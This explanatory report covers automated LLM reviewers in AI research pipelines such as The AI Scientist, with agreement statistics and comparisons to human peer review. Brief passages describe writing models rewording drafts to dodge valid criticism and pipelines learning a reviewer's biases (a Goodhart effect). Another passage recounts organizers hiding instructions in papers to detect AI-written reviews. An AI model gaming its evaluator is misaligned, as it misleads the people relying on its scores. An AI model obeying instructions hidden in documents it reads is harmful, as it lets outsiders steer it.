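# Automated reviewers and self-critique as quality control in AI research pipelines

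## What does an automated reviewer do in a research pipeline?

An automated reviewer is a language model, or several working together, that reads a research paper or proposed idea and returns scores, written comments and often a recommendation to accept or reject, much as a human referee would. Developers build them into AI research pipelines, which are programs that use language models to propose hypotheses, run experiments and write papers. The same model often does both the writing and the reviewing. When a pipeline uses a model's review to revise its own output, the process is usually called self-critique.

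Automated reviewers follow the pattern of peer review at machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, which are more prestigious in that field than journals. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, list the stages as submission, review, author rebuttal, discussion, meta-review and final decision. Each reviewer fills in a form with a summary of the paper, its strengths and weaknesses, and several numerical scores. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of submissions, then weighs the reviews in a meta-review and recommends acceptance or rejection. Much of this is public on the website OpenReview, which hosts papers together with their reviews and decisions. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, point out that ICLR is the only major machine learning conference to release all its decisions, including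 rejections, which makes it the obvious place to compare automated verdicts with human ones.

Lu and colleagues describe The AI Scientist, a pipeline from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a version of the same paper with a different author order, includes the prompts and running costs. When people supply some starting code, a finished paper costs about $10 to $15. One run on a single research topic, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, turned 51 ideas into 37 papers; a run takes about 12 hours. With three reviewers each, those papers would need 111 human reviews, mostly of weak work. Their average automated score was just under 3, on a scale where 4 means "borderline reject". Sakana AI says it built an automated reviewer to evaluate machine-written science "without exhausting human reviewers".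 A later mode, which writes its own code from scratch, seems to cost more. Gadget Review's *AI-Authored Paper Passes Peer Review, Academia Completely Loses Its Mind* puts one of its papers at roughly $140, though that figure is second-hand.

### One paper's way through The AI Scientist

Yamada and colleagues examine one paper in detail, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", which is about diffusion models. These models learn to turn random noise into realistic data, in this case simple two-dimensional patterns of points, including one shaped like a dinosaur. The idea, from the sixth round of brainstorming, was to split the network into two branches, one for the overall shape and one for fine detail.

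The prompt that asks the model for a new idea also tells it to rate the idea from 1 to 10 and to be "cautious and realistic". In this first judgment, the model gave its own idea 9 for interestingness, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty. A literature search then marked the idea as new.

Next came the experiments. "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising" is a product of the mode with starting code, which works through a plan of up to five experiments in a straight line and feeds error messages back to a coding assistant when something crashes. No model had to choose between rival versions. The newer, template-free mode does have that choice, and it adds two more points of judgment:

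- **Choice among branches.** The system grows a tree of experiments, in which each node is a script together with its results. GPT-4o picks which working nodes to develop further, looking at performance figures, the course of training and the quality of the plots. At the end of each of four stages a model evaluator selects one node as the starting point for the next stage, and the pipeline drops the rest.
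- **Critique of figures.** A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, checks each plot for things like missing legends, unclear labels or a misleading display. If it flags a problem, the node gets the label "buggy", the same label that a crash earns.

The system then reviews its own draft. For the denoising paper, it made several editing passes over the manuscript. In the template-free mode, the model writes the whole text in one pass, then reconsiders it over repeated rounds, using formatting checks and the vision model's comments on figures and captions.

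The full review comes last. The Automated Reviewer, which the developers built, criticized the denoising paper for testing only on simple two-dimensional data. Its review also included questions about why performance varied so much between datasets and how the upscaling step affected the input to the fine-detail branch. The second question was close to a real coding error that the developers found in the upscaling layer. They thought the concerns were valid but that the review had only partly caught the paper's true shortcomings.

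So a model evaluates the work at four or five points before any person sees the paper. Lu and colleagues report testing only the last of these evaluations against human decisions. The idea ratings, the choice of branches and the self-edits rely on prompts and on the developers' impression that they help.

### How the Automated Reviewer works

The design is simpler than the name might suggest. It has four steps.

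1. A software library, PyMuPDF, pulls the raw text out of the PDF. The images in the figures drop out at this point. The team tried a variant with a vision model, saw no consistent gain and left it out.
2. The text goes to OpenAI's o4-mini, with a prompt that casts the model as a researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue and supplies the NeurIPS review form and guidelines. The model returns a structured review: a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, limitations, ethical concerns, and scores for soundness, presentation, contribution, overall quality and the reviewer's confidence. It also gives a preliminary accept or reject.
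3. The system repeats this until it has five reviews. The model and the prompt are the same each time, so the reviews differ only through the randomness with which a language model picks its words.
4. The same model receives all five reviews under a new prompt, which casts it as an area chair. The prompt tells it to be "critical and cautious", to find consensus and to respect every reviewer's opinion. Its meta-review contains the final decision.

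The five reviews in step 3 all come from one model, so they are less independent than reviews by five people with different educations and concerns. Averaging them reduces random variation, but if o4-mini tends to miss some kind of flaw, all five reviews will probably miss it, and so will the area chair.

The first version of the reviewer was more elaborate. *The AI Scientist* (2024) used GPT-4o with five rounds of self-reflection, an ensemble of five reviews, and one example of a human review in the prompt. When the team later tested these additions one at a time on o4-mini, only the ensemble improved every measure, and they dropped the other additions.

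The Automated Reviewer runs no literature search, so it has only the model's background knowledge for judging whether a contribution is new. It also has no access to the code or the experiment logs. Yamada and colleagues withheld the logs to keep the comparison with human reviewers fair, since human reviewers usually work from the finished paper. That is reasonable for a benchmark but odder for quality control inside a pipeline, where the logs are readily available.

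### Four uses of a review

Developers put the output of an automated reviewer to four uses, and how much its mistakes matter depends a great deal on which one.

One use of an automated reviewer is to measure a research system's performance. Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with a range of language models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, and had the Automated Reviewer score the papers. Papers written with newer models scored higher. They also tested different computing budgets, with the system writing six papers at each budget and the reviewer scoring each paper five times. These scores are for people to read and don't change anything in the pipeline.

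Another is to filter, keeping the outputs that score well and discarding the rest, which is how experiment branches are chosen. The AI Scientist's developers didn't trust a model to choose the final manuscripts. They selected the three papers they submitted to an ICLR workshop in 2025 themselves, in one case picking a single write-up out of 24. Yamada, Lange and colleagues, in *THE AI SCIENTIST-v2*, compare this to a professor deciding which student's work is ready to submit.

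Reviews can also guide revision. Sakana AI suggested in 2024 that the generated reviews could help improve a project or inform later rounds of ideas. *AppliedScientist* (2026), for example, is a system that revises a paper over five rounds of reviewer feedback, running new experiments and searching the literature. This takes about nine hours and costs about $65 per paper. Most of the money is spent on model calls for the revisions and experiments, and much less on the reviews.

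The fourth use is as a reward in training. Training adjusts the writing model's parameters so that it produces more of what the reviewer scored highly. Wu and colleagues describe CycleResearcher, in which a model trained to imitate human reviewers' scores supplies the training signal for another model that writes manuscripts.

Errors do more harm in the later uses than in measurement. Suppose a reviewer gives an extra half point to any paper with a long appendix. In a comparison of two systems that write equally long appendices, this bias cancels out, but if one system writes longer appendices, the bias can distort the comparison. Random errors also shrink when scores are averaged over enough papers.

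Reviewer error does more harm in filtering, because picking the top scorers also picks papers that the reviewer overrated. A paper's score can be written as *s* = *q* + *e*, where *q* is its real quality and *e* is the reviewer's error. If the two are independent, bell-shaped and equally spread out, then on average half of the gap between a winning paper's score and the average score is error. The papers with long appendices will be over-represented among the winners. The harm is limited, though, because the filter can only choose from papers the pipeline has already written.

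When a pipeline uses an automated reviewer for revision, the writing model receives the reviewer's comments and changes the draft in response. If the reviewer requests more supplementary material, the next draft will have it. A mistaken comment can do harm by leading the writing model to remove a correct claim. When a comment correctly identifies a weakness, the model can fix the problem or, usually with less work, reword the passage so that the complaint no longer comes up.

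A pipeline trained on its reviewer's scores learns the reviewer's biases. If the reviewer favors long appendices, every later paper comes with one, whoever reviews it, and the developers may not notice because the score they would check has gone up. Economists and AI researchers call this a Goodhart effect, in which a measure stops being a good guide to quality once somebody optimizes for it. This doesn't rule out training a pipeline on its reviewer's scores, but a reviewer that is accurate enough for comparing two systems may be far too inaccurate to provide a training reward. Testing it on papers by people who never saw the reviewer can't settle whether it is accurate enough for training.

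### Measures of agreement

Studies of automated reviewers mostly measure how often they agree with humans, using half a dozen statistics. Ten hypothetical papers can show how these statistics work. The conference accepted four of them, and the automated reviewer accepts any paper it scores at 6 or above.

| Paper | Average human score | Conference decision | Automated score | Automated decision |
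|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | accept | 7 | accept |
| B | 7 | accept | 6 | accept |
| C | 7 | accept | 7 | accept |
| D | 6 | accept | 4 | reject |
| E | 5 | reject | 6 | accept |
| F | 5 | reject | 5 | reject |
| G | 4 | reject | 6 | accept |
| H | 4 | reject | 4 | reject |
| I | 3 | reject | 5 | reject |
| J | 3 | reject | 3 | reject |

Plain accuracy is the share of decisions that match, which here is seven out of ten. It can overstate a reviewer's skill, because one that rejected every paper would score 60% on this table, and more at a conference that accepts a smaller share of papers.

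The false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that the automated reviewer would accept, here two of six (E and G), or 33%. The false negative rate is the share of accepted papers that it would reject, here one of four (D), or 25%. The two rates trade off against each other. Raising the acceptance threshold from 6 to 7 cuts the false positive rate to zero but doubles the false negative rate to 50%. A one-line change to the prompt can also shift the balance. When Yamada and colleagues told their reviewer to lean towards rejection if uncertain, its false positive rate fell from 45% to 18% and its false negative rate rose from 15% to 41%.

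Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers judged correctly (75%) and the share of rejected papers judged correctly (67%), which gives 71%. Guessing scores 50%, and so does rejecting every paper, which is why balanced accuracy is a better headline number than plain accuracy. But it doesn't show the mix of errors, which changed considerably in the experiment with the stricter prompt even though balanced accuracy only rose from 72% to 73%.

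The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, both calculated for acceptances only. Precision is the share of the machine's accepts that are right (three of five, or 0.60), and recall is the share of true accepts that it finds (three of four, or 0.75). F1 is therefore 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. It gives no credit for correct rejections, so it favors lenient reviewers. A reviewer that accepted all ten papers would still score 0.57.

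Two more statistics, AUC and correlation, use the reviewer's scores and ignore its decisions. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher automated score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. It is 0.77 for this table, and guessing gives 0.5. Correlation measures how closely the automated scores rise and fall with the human ones, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Here it is 0.68. If the reviewer added two points to every paper's score, the correlation would still be 0.68, but the reviewer would accept nine of the ten papers and its false positive rate would be 83%. A high correlation therefore shows that a reviewer ranks papers much as people do, but not whether its acceptance threshold is right.

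All of these count the human verdict as the right answer. Even if the committee was wrong to reject paper G, and it was the best of the ten, the machine's acceptance of it still counts as a false positive in the table.

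## How much do human reviewers agree with each other?

Human reviewers agree with each other only moderately. When two committees at a leading machine learning conference judged the same papers separately, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Individual reviewers agree much less than committees do. Developers often call an automated reviewer "human-level" if it matches human decisions about as well as humans match one another, which is a modest standard given these figures.

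### The two NeurIPS experiments

NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review a random tenth of its submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as program chairs in 2014. They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions, split the reviewers into two committees at random and the area chairs by hand, and had each committee judge the papers independently. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (26%). Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, but this is a rough estimate because each accepted only 43 or 44. Cortes and Lawrence think a second committee would accept anywhere from 38% to a little over 60% of the papers accepted by the first.

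The 2021 experiment, described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023), was about five times larger. Two committees of reviewers and area chairs evaluated each of 882 papers without knowing that a second copy existed. They disagreed on whether to accept 203 of the papers, or 23.0%. If both had accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with 77% if decisions had been random.

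The 23% figure includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, so the committees had no chance to disagree on them. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) excludes these papers and gets 26.6%, almost the same as in 2014, though submissions had grown more than fivefold. Huang also simulated pairs of committees from public ICLR scores for 2017 to 2025 and found disagreement of 20–25% with no clear trend. The simulation probably underestimates disagreement, since it gave only 22% when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

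Rejections look much more consistent than acceptances, mostly because they are more common. One committee accepted only 15% of the papers that the other rejected. Random decisions would have given 23%, so the committees beat chance by about a third for both acceptances and rejections. They barely beat chance when choosing papers for talks. One committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, and they had only three in common.

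A flaw in the 2021 experiment may have increased disagreement between the committees. Authors knew about both copies of their paper, and some put most of their effort into answering the reviews of the copy with better scores. For 50 papers, they replied only to reviews of the copy with the higher average score.

### The "human" row in The AI Scientist's results

Yamada and colleagues use the 2021 experiment as the human baseline for their Automated Reviewer. Their figures follow from these counts, without the withdrawn papers:

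| | Committee 2 accepts | Committee 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepts | 99 | 107 |
| Committee 1 rejects | 96 | 462 |

Committee 1 supplies the "right" answers here, and committee 2 plays the reviewer under test.

- **Accuracy** is (99 + 462) / 764, or 73%.
- **Sensitivity**, another name for recall, is 99 / 206, or 0.48. The false negative rate is therefore 0.52.
- **Specificity**, its counterpart for rejected papers, is 462 / 558, or 0.83. The false positive rate is 0.17.
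- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of 0.481 and 0.828, which is about 0.65.
- **F1** is 2 × 99 / (206 + 195), or 0.49.

Yamada and colleagues report the balanced accuracy as 0.66, probably because they averaged two rounded figures, 0.48 and 0.83, and then rounded the result. Swapping the committees' roles also gives 0.66, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

Rejecting every paper would also give 73% accuracy here (558 of 764). F1 depends on the acceptance rate. Accepting every paper would give an F1 of 0.42 on this table, but 0.61 on a set of papers with a 44% acceptance rate.

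The label "Human" for this row is also slightly misleading. The row shows how well one committee's decision, made by several reviewers and an area chair after an author rebuttal and a discussion, predicts another committee's decision. A person reading a paper alone would probably do worse.

### Correlations between scores

Published correlations between human reviewers' scores range from 0.14 to almost 0.6. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.18 between pairs of reviewers across all ICLR 2026 papers and 0.14 in a sample of 60. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) reports 0.26 in ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for computational linguistics conferences. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports 0.20 for ICLR 2027 and cites Jiang and Ng's figure of 0.41 for ICLR 2025.

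| Papers | Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, sample of 60 | two reviewers | 0.14 |
| ICLR 2026, all | two reviewers | 0.18 |
| ICLR 2027, all with three reviews | one reviewer and the mean of two others | 0.20 |
| ACL Rolling Review, 2024–2025 | two reviewers | 0.26 |
| ICLR 2025 | two reviewers | 0.41 |
| NeurIPS 2014 | means of two committees, after calibration | 0.55 |
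| NeurIPS 2021 | means of two committees, final scores | 0.59 |

The two ICLR 2026 figures are compatible because the smaller sample, with 359 pairs of reviews, has a margin of error of at least ±0.10.

Most of the gap between 0.18 and 0.55 comes from averaging. The NeurIPS figures are correlations between committee averages, in which the quirks of individual reviewers partly cancel out. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if two reviewers correlate at *r*, the averages of two groups of *k* reviewers correlate at *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Solving for *r* with three reviewers per committee converts the 0.55 from 2014 to 0.29 for two single reviewers. Huang does the same calculation for 2021 and gets 0.26 or 0.32, depending on whether a committee had four reviewers or three.

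Differences in leniency explain a little more of the disagreement. The 2014 chairs corrected scores for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous. Their model splits the variance of a score into 1.28 for the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, 0.24 for the reviewer's general leniency and 1.27 for that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. Removing leniency raises the expected correlation between two reviewers only from 0.46 to 0.50.

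This model is the source of the often-repeated claim that half of a review score is subjective. Cortes and Lawrence treat its correlation of 0.50 as consistent with the 0.55 they measured between committees, but the model predicts 0.50 between two single reviewers and 0.75 between averages of three. The subjective share may therefore be well over half. One possible explanation for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee read each other's comments and move closer together, which would inflate the model's estimate of their shared insight into the paper. Huang raises this problem with the ICLR data. In the 2021 experiment, the correlation between committees rose only from 0.575 for initial scores to 0.586 for final scores, so discussion did little to bring the two committees together.

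The difference between ICLR 2025 and ICLR 2026 is harder to explain. Baumann and colleagues use scores from before the rebuttal, while the 2025 figure may include changes made afterwards. But in an ICLR study cited by Huang, disagreement fell by only 9–10% after rebuttal, which seems too little to double a correlation.

Clustered ratings may also lower the ICLR 2026 figure. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) finds that ratings that year clustered around the acceptance threshold, and when most papers get similar scores, small disagreements between reviewers outweigh the differences between papers. If papers were accepted solely by highest average score, changing one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by one step would flip about 30% of decisions. Clustering also inflates exact agreement, since two reviewers can easily give the same middling score by chance. In *DeepInstructor* (2026),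 34% of 112,001 pairs of ICLR reviewers gave identical scores, and 20% were at least four points apart.

### The ceiling that noise sets

When human scores are this noisy, even a perfect judge of papers can't agree with them closely. As before, a score is *s* = *q* + *e*, where *q* is the paper's merit and *e* is the reviewer's error. For ICLR 2026, the highest agreement such a judge could reach follows in three steps.

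1. If errors are independent of merit and of each other, the correlation between two reviewers equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from merit. That share is 0.18.
2. Averaging four reviews leaves the merit part unchanged and cuts the error variance to a quarter. Merit's share of the average, known as its reliability, is 4 × 0.18 / (1 + 3 × 0.18), or 0.47.
3. A judge who knew *q* exactly would correlate with a score at the square root of its reliability. That gives √0.18 = 0.42 with one reviewer and √0.47 = 0.68 with the average of four.

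A fifth human reviewer would correlate with the same average at only √(0.18 × 0.47), or 0.29. An automated reviewer that scored 0.40 would beat a typical human on this measure but still fall far short of the 0.68 that a perfect judge would score.

The ceiling depends heavily on which correlation goes into the calculation:

| Correlation between two reviewers | Reliability of the average of four | Perfect judge with that average | Perfect judge with one reviewer | Another human with that average |
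|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (ICLR 2026) | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 0.26 (NeurIPS 2021, estimated) | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 0.41 (ICLR 2025) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The derivation assumes that all reviewers are equally noisy and that their errors are independent. Their errors are not independent if reviewers influence each other or paste the paper into the same chatbot. The derivation then counts their shared errors as merit, so the true ceiling is lower than the calculated one.

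"Merit" in this model means whatever reviewers' judgments have in common. If most reviewers like fashionable topics, that preference is part of *q*. A program could then get close to the ceiling by learning the preference, even if it weren't very good at judging science, while an excellent judge who ignored fashion would fall short.

### What the disagreement means

After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and senior area chairs of the 203 disputed papers what had happened, and received answers about 99 of them. Respondents considered the paper borderline, with no real disagreement, in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in 7%. The area chairs had also marked which of their decisions could easily have gone the other way. Counting those cases as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23% to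 16%.

Some of the disagreement is noise, meaning that the same people might have decided differently on another day. But on 24 papers, two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite decisions, which is hard to explain as chance variation on borderline papers.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what reviewers value. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers weigh clarity, rigor, originality and significance differently when they combine them into one score. In a survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors, even co-authors, who know their joint papers well, disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

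Reviewers also disagree because their expertise and attention differ. In some of the disputed cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. Agreement statistics don't distinguish these oversights from differences in taste, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to catch bad research.

Reviewers can agree with each other and still judge papers badly. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that would agree perfectly, but for a bad reason, because both accept papers based on the number of references. They argue that inconsistent mistakes may be better than consistent ones, because a consistent mistake shuts out the same kind of paper every time. This problem seems more serious for an automated reviewer, which can apply the same bias to every paper it reads.

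### Did the scores predict citations?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers' answers to a separate yes-or-no question about potential impact correlated slightly better with citations, at 0.16. The best predictor was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25, perhaps because reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers.

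They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found a weak correlation of 0.22 between scores and citations. They conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones. The data from *Review Arcade* are consistent with this, with reviewers correlating at 0.41 on rejected papers and 0.21 on accepted ones, although the first figure covers only 26 papers. Reviewers did miss some influential work in 2014, including a rejected paper that went on to collect more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

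The near-zero correlation for accepted papers is weaker evidence against reviewers than it looks. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation. Citations also depend on how popular the topic is and whether the paper provides useful software, and reviewers were not asked to predict either in their main score.

### AI-written reviews in the human data

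Some recent reviews presented as human were written by AI. Baumann and colleagues use labels from Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text, which classed 15,899 of 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. To check the labels, they searched paper authors' comments for complaints about machine-written reviews and found 58 cases. Pangram had flagged 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated and two as fully human. Authors presumably complain about the most obvious cases, so this check doesn't show how well Pangram detects subtler ones. Baumann and colleagues also cite earlier work that found almost no false alarms on ICLR reviews from 2022.

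Bans don't fully solve the problem. Semafor reports that the organizers of ICML 2026 hid instructions in the papers they sent out, telling any AI system to include certain phrases in its review. They rejected the submissions of reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but whose reviews contained the phrases. Baumann and colleagues report that the organizers flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. The true share of rule-breakers is probably higher, since anyone who deleted the phrases would not have been caught.

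The 0.18 correlation for ICLR 2026 appears to include the AI-written reviews, because it covers 112,180 pairs, about as many as the full set of 75,800 reviews would produce. If the AI-written reviews were spread evenly, about 38% of the pairs would contain at least one. They could raise or lower the correlation, because AI reviewers tend to agree with each other more than humans do but may agree less with humans. Recalculating the correlation without the flagged reviews would give a cleaner baseline. The NeurIPS experiments avoid this problem because both took place before the release of ChatGPT, but they are five and twelve years old.

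## Do automated reviewers reach the same verdicts as human reviewers?

Automated reviewers can agree with a conference's decisions about as well as a second human committee would, but they make different mistakes. The Automated Reviewer has a balanced accuracy of 66–69% on ICLR papers, against 66% for human committees at NeurIPS, yet it accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. Agreement on scores is much less predictable, with published correlations between machine and human scores ranging from zero to 0.62. Much of that spread comes from which papers and models the researchers chose.

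### The Automated Reviewer's validation

Yamada and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer on two sets of ICLR papers. One had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions o4-mini might have seen in training. The other came from 2025, after the model's training data ends.

| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
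| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Share of papers the conference accepted | 27% | 35% | 44% |

The drop in balanced accuracy from 69% to 66% is within the margins of error (4 and 3 points), so even if the model remembered some older decisions, memory can't have helped much. With equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, the difference in accuracy between the machine and the human committee wasn't statistically significant in either period. Plain accuracy is less impressive, because rejecting all the older papers would also have scored 65%.

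The Automated Reviewer clearly beats the humans only on F1 score, a lead that Yamada and colleagues report is statistically significant. The lead comes mostly from the acceptance rate and from leniency. When 35% of papers are acceptable, a rule that accepts every paper has a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.35 / 1.35, or 0.52, which is already higher than the human score of 0.49.

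A fairer comparison would have both reviewers judge pools with the same share of acceptable papers. If the human committee kept its error rates but judged a pool with 35% acceptable papers, its F1 would rise to 0.53, and with 44% it would reach 0.57. These adjustments would remove about a third of the automated reviewer's lead on the older papers and nearly half of its lead on the 2025 papers.

Leniency can account for the rest. The error rates imply that the Automated Reviewer accepted about 58% of the older papers and 66% of the 2025 papers, far more than ICLR did. We can separate leniency from skill by assuming that a reviewer places papers on a scale where the accepted and rejected ones form two bell curves of equal width. The human committee's error rates then imply that the centers of the curves are 0.90 standard deviations apart. If that committee had lowered its bar until it missed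 only 17% of the accepted papers, it would have let through 52% of the rejected ones, the same error rates as the Automated Reviewer's for 2025. On the older papers, the Automated Reviewer does slightly better than the committee, with a separation of 1.08.

The Automated Reviewer seems comparable to humans at telling accepted papers from rejected ones, but not better. Even that comparison uses different papers for the humans and the Automated Reviewer. Yamada and colleagues concede that ICLR and NeurIPS submissions differ and that this could explain the higher F1. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, also point out that the public ICLR dataset, which Yamada and colleagues drew on, contains papers already revised in response to reviewers' feedback. Researchers whose papers are accepted have more reason to revise carefully, which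 may make the two groups easier to tell apart than they were for the original reviewers.

### How the model and the prompt move the bar

The Automated Reviewer's leniency comes from a particular model and prompt. Yamada and colleagues varied each in turn, using single reviews instead of the ensemble.

| Version | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 3% | 63% |
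| GPT-4o | 3% | 88% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 65% | 58% |
| o4-mini | 45% | 15% | 72% |
| o4-mini, told to accept if uncertain | 88% | 0% | 56% |
| o4-mini, told to reject if uncertain | 18% | 41% | 73% |

The margins of error on balanced accuracy are 10 to 13 points, so most of the ranking in the last column is uncertain. The error rates differ by far more than their margins. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed three-quarters of the rejected papers, while GPT-4o rejected nearly nine in ten of the accepted ones. A developer who replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o without checking the threshold would go from filtering out very few papers to filtering out almost all of them.

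Adding one instruction has a similar effect. When told to accept papers if uncertain, o4-mini accepted every paper that ICLR had accepted and 88% of those that ICLR had rejected.

The strict version has almost the same false positive rate as the human committee and misses fewer accepted papers. Its accuracy is 74%, up from 65% with the base prompt. Yamada and colleagues judged that neither instruction brought a meaningful improvement and kept the base prompt. The two versions do score about the same on F1 (0.61 against 0.62) and balanced accuracy. For discarding weak papers, however, the strict version looks like a much better choice.

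### What gets through the filter

A false positive rate of 45% does the most harm when few papers in the pool are "good", meaning that the conference would accept them. Calculating the harm requires only the share of good papers and the two error rates.

Take 1,000 papers, of which 350 are good, and give them to a reviewer with the Automated Reviewer's error rates for 2017–2024.

- It passes 83% of the 350 good papers, or about 290.
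- It also passes 45% of the 650 others, or about 293.
- Roughly half of the 583 papers that get through are therefore good.

If only 50 of the 1,000 papers are good, the reviewer passes about 42 of them, along with 428 of the other 950. Only 9% of the papers it passes are good, compared with 5% in the pool, and someone still has to read all 470.

The same sum for the other reviewers gives the share of good papers among those that pass:

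| Reviewer | 35% of the pool is good | 5% of the pool is good |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer | 50% | 9% |
| o4-mini, told to reject if uncertain | 64% | 15% |
| Human committee | 60% | 13% |

A human committee would also do badly with the poorer pool. For half of the papers it passes from that pool to be good, the Automated Reviewer would have to cut its false positive rate to about 4% without rejecting any more good papers than it does now.

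The example assumes that the error rates are the same in both pools, and they may not be. Many of the papers that ICLR rejects are competent work that fell a little short, and very poor papers should be easier to reject. The AI Scientist's own output offers some support for this. Four language models produced a total of 101 papers on diffusion models, and the Automated Reviewer gave none of them more than a 4, or "borderline reject", so it would have accepted none of them if its decisions followed its scores. The 9% could therefore be too pessimistic for a pool full of obviously bad papers. It seems more realistic for a pipeline whose failures look like ordinary conference rejections, which is likely to become the case as the models that write the papers improve.

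### Correlations with human scores

Most other researchers have compared scores, which avoids choosing a threshold. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 random ICLR 2026 papers. GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.26 with those of individual human reviewers, compared with 0.14 between pairs of humans. Claude's scores correlated at 0.12, which is not clearly different from zero.

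Fichtl and colleagues had models score 50 random ICLR 2026 submissions in the versions that the human reviewers had seen. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score, Qwen3's 0.13 and Llama 4's −0.01. Llama 4 gave almost every paper an 8, so its scores varied too little to track the human ones. It averaged 8.00 for accepted papers and 8.03 for rejected ones.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu et al., 2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to simulate a review committee, with three reviewers, an author rebuttal and an area chair. On 100 ICLR 2025 papers, the committee's scores had a correlation of 0.50 with human scores.

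The only comparison across conferences is *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Sakana AI. The team ran four review systems, including the Automated Reviewer, on about 100 papers from each of three conferences. One of the systems gives no scores, so the team used GPT-4.1 to infer a score from the text of every review. Its inferred scores for human reviews correlated with the true scores at 0.68 to 0.78, so this method adds some noise.

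| Reviewer | Papers | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 from ICLR 2026 | average human score | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 | same 50 | average human score | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 | same 50 | average human score | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60 from ICLR 2026 | one reviewer | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | same 60 | one reviewer | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 committee | 100 from ICLR 2025, none borderline | human score for the paper | 0.50 |
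| Automated Reviewer | 100 from ICLR 2025 | human score for the paper | 0.54 |
| Automated Reviewer | 101 from ICML 2025 | human score for the paper | 0.44 |
| Automated Reviewer | 102 from NeurIPS 2024 | human score for the paper | 0.33 |

Teo and colleagues' new system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.59, 0.43 and 0.45 on the same three sets. The system could search the web during this test, and the decisions and reviews for these papers are online, so the 0.59 may be inflated. Fichtl and colleagues turned search off for this reason.

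### Why the correlations differ so much

Part of the spread arises because GPT-5.1's 0.26 is a correlation with single reviewers and GPT-5's 0.62 is a correlation with averages. Given the ICLR 2026 reliabilities from the previous section, a correlation of 0.26 with one reviewer corresponds to about 0.42 with the average of four. Another human's correlation with that average would be 0.29, and a perfect judge's would be 0.68.

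The samples are also small. GPT-5's measured correlation of 0.62, from 50 papers, is compatible with a true value from about 0.41 to 0.77. For GPT-5.1, with 60 papers, the range around 0.42 is about 0.19 to 0.61. The ranges overlap, so the two results may not disagree, though it would be surprising if GPT-5 really came as close to a perfect judge as 0.62 suggests.

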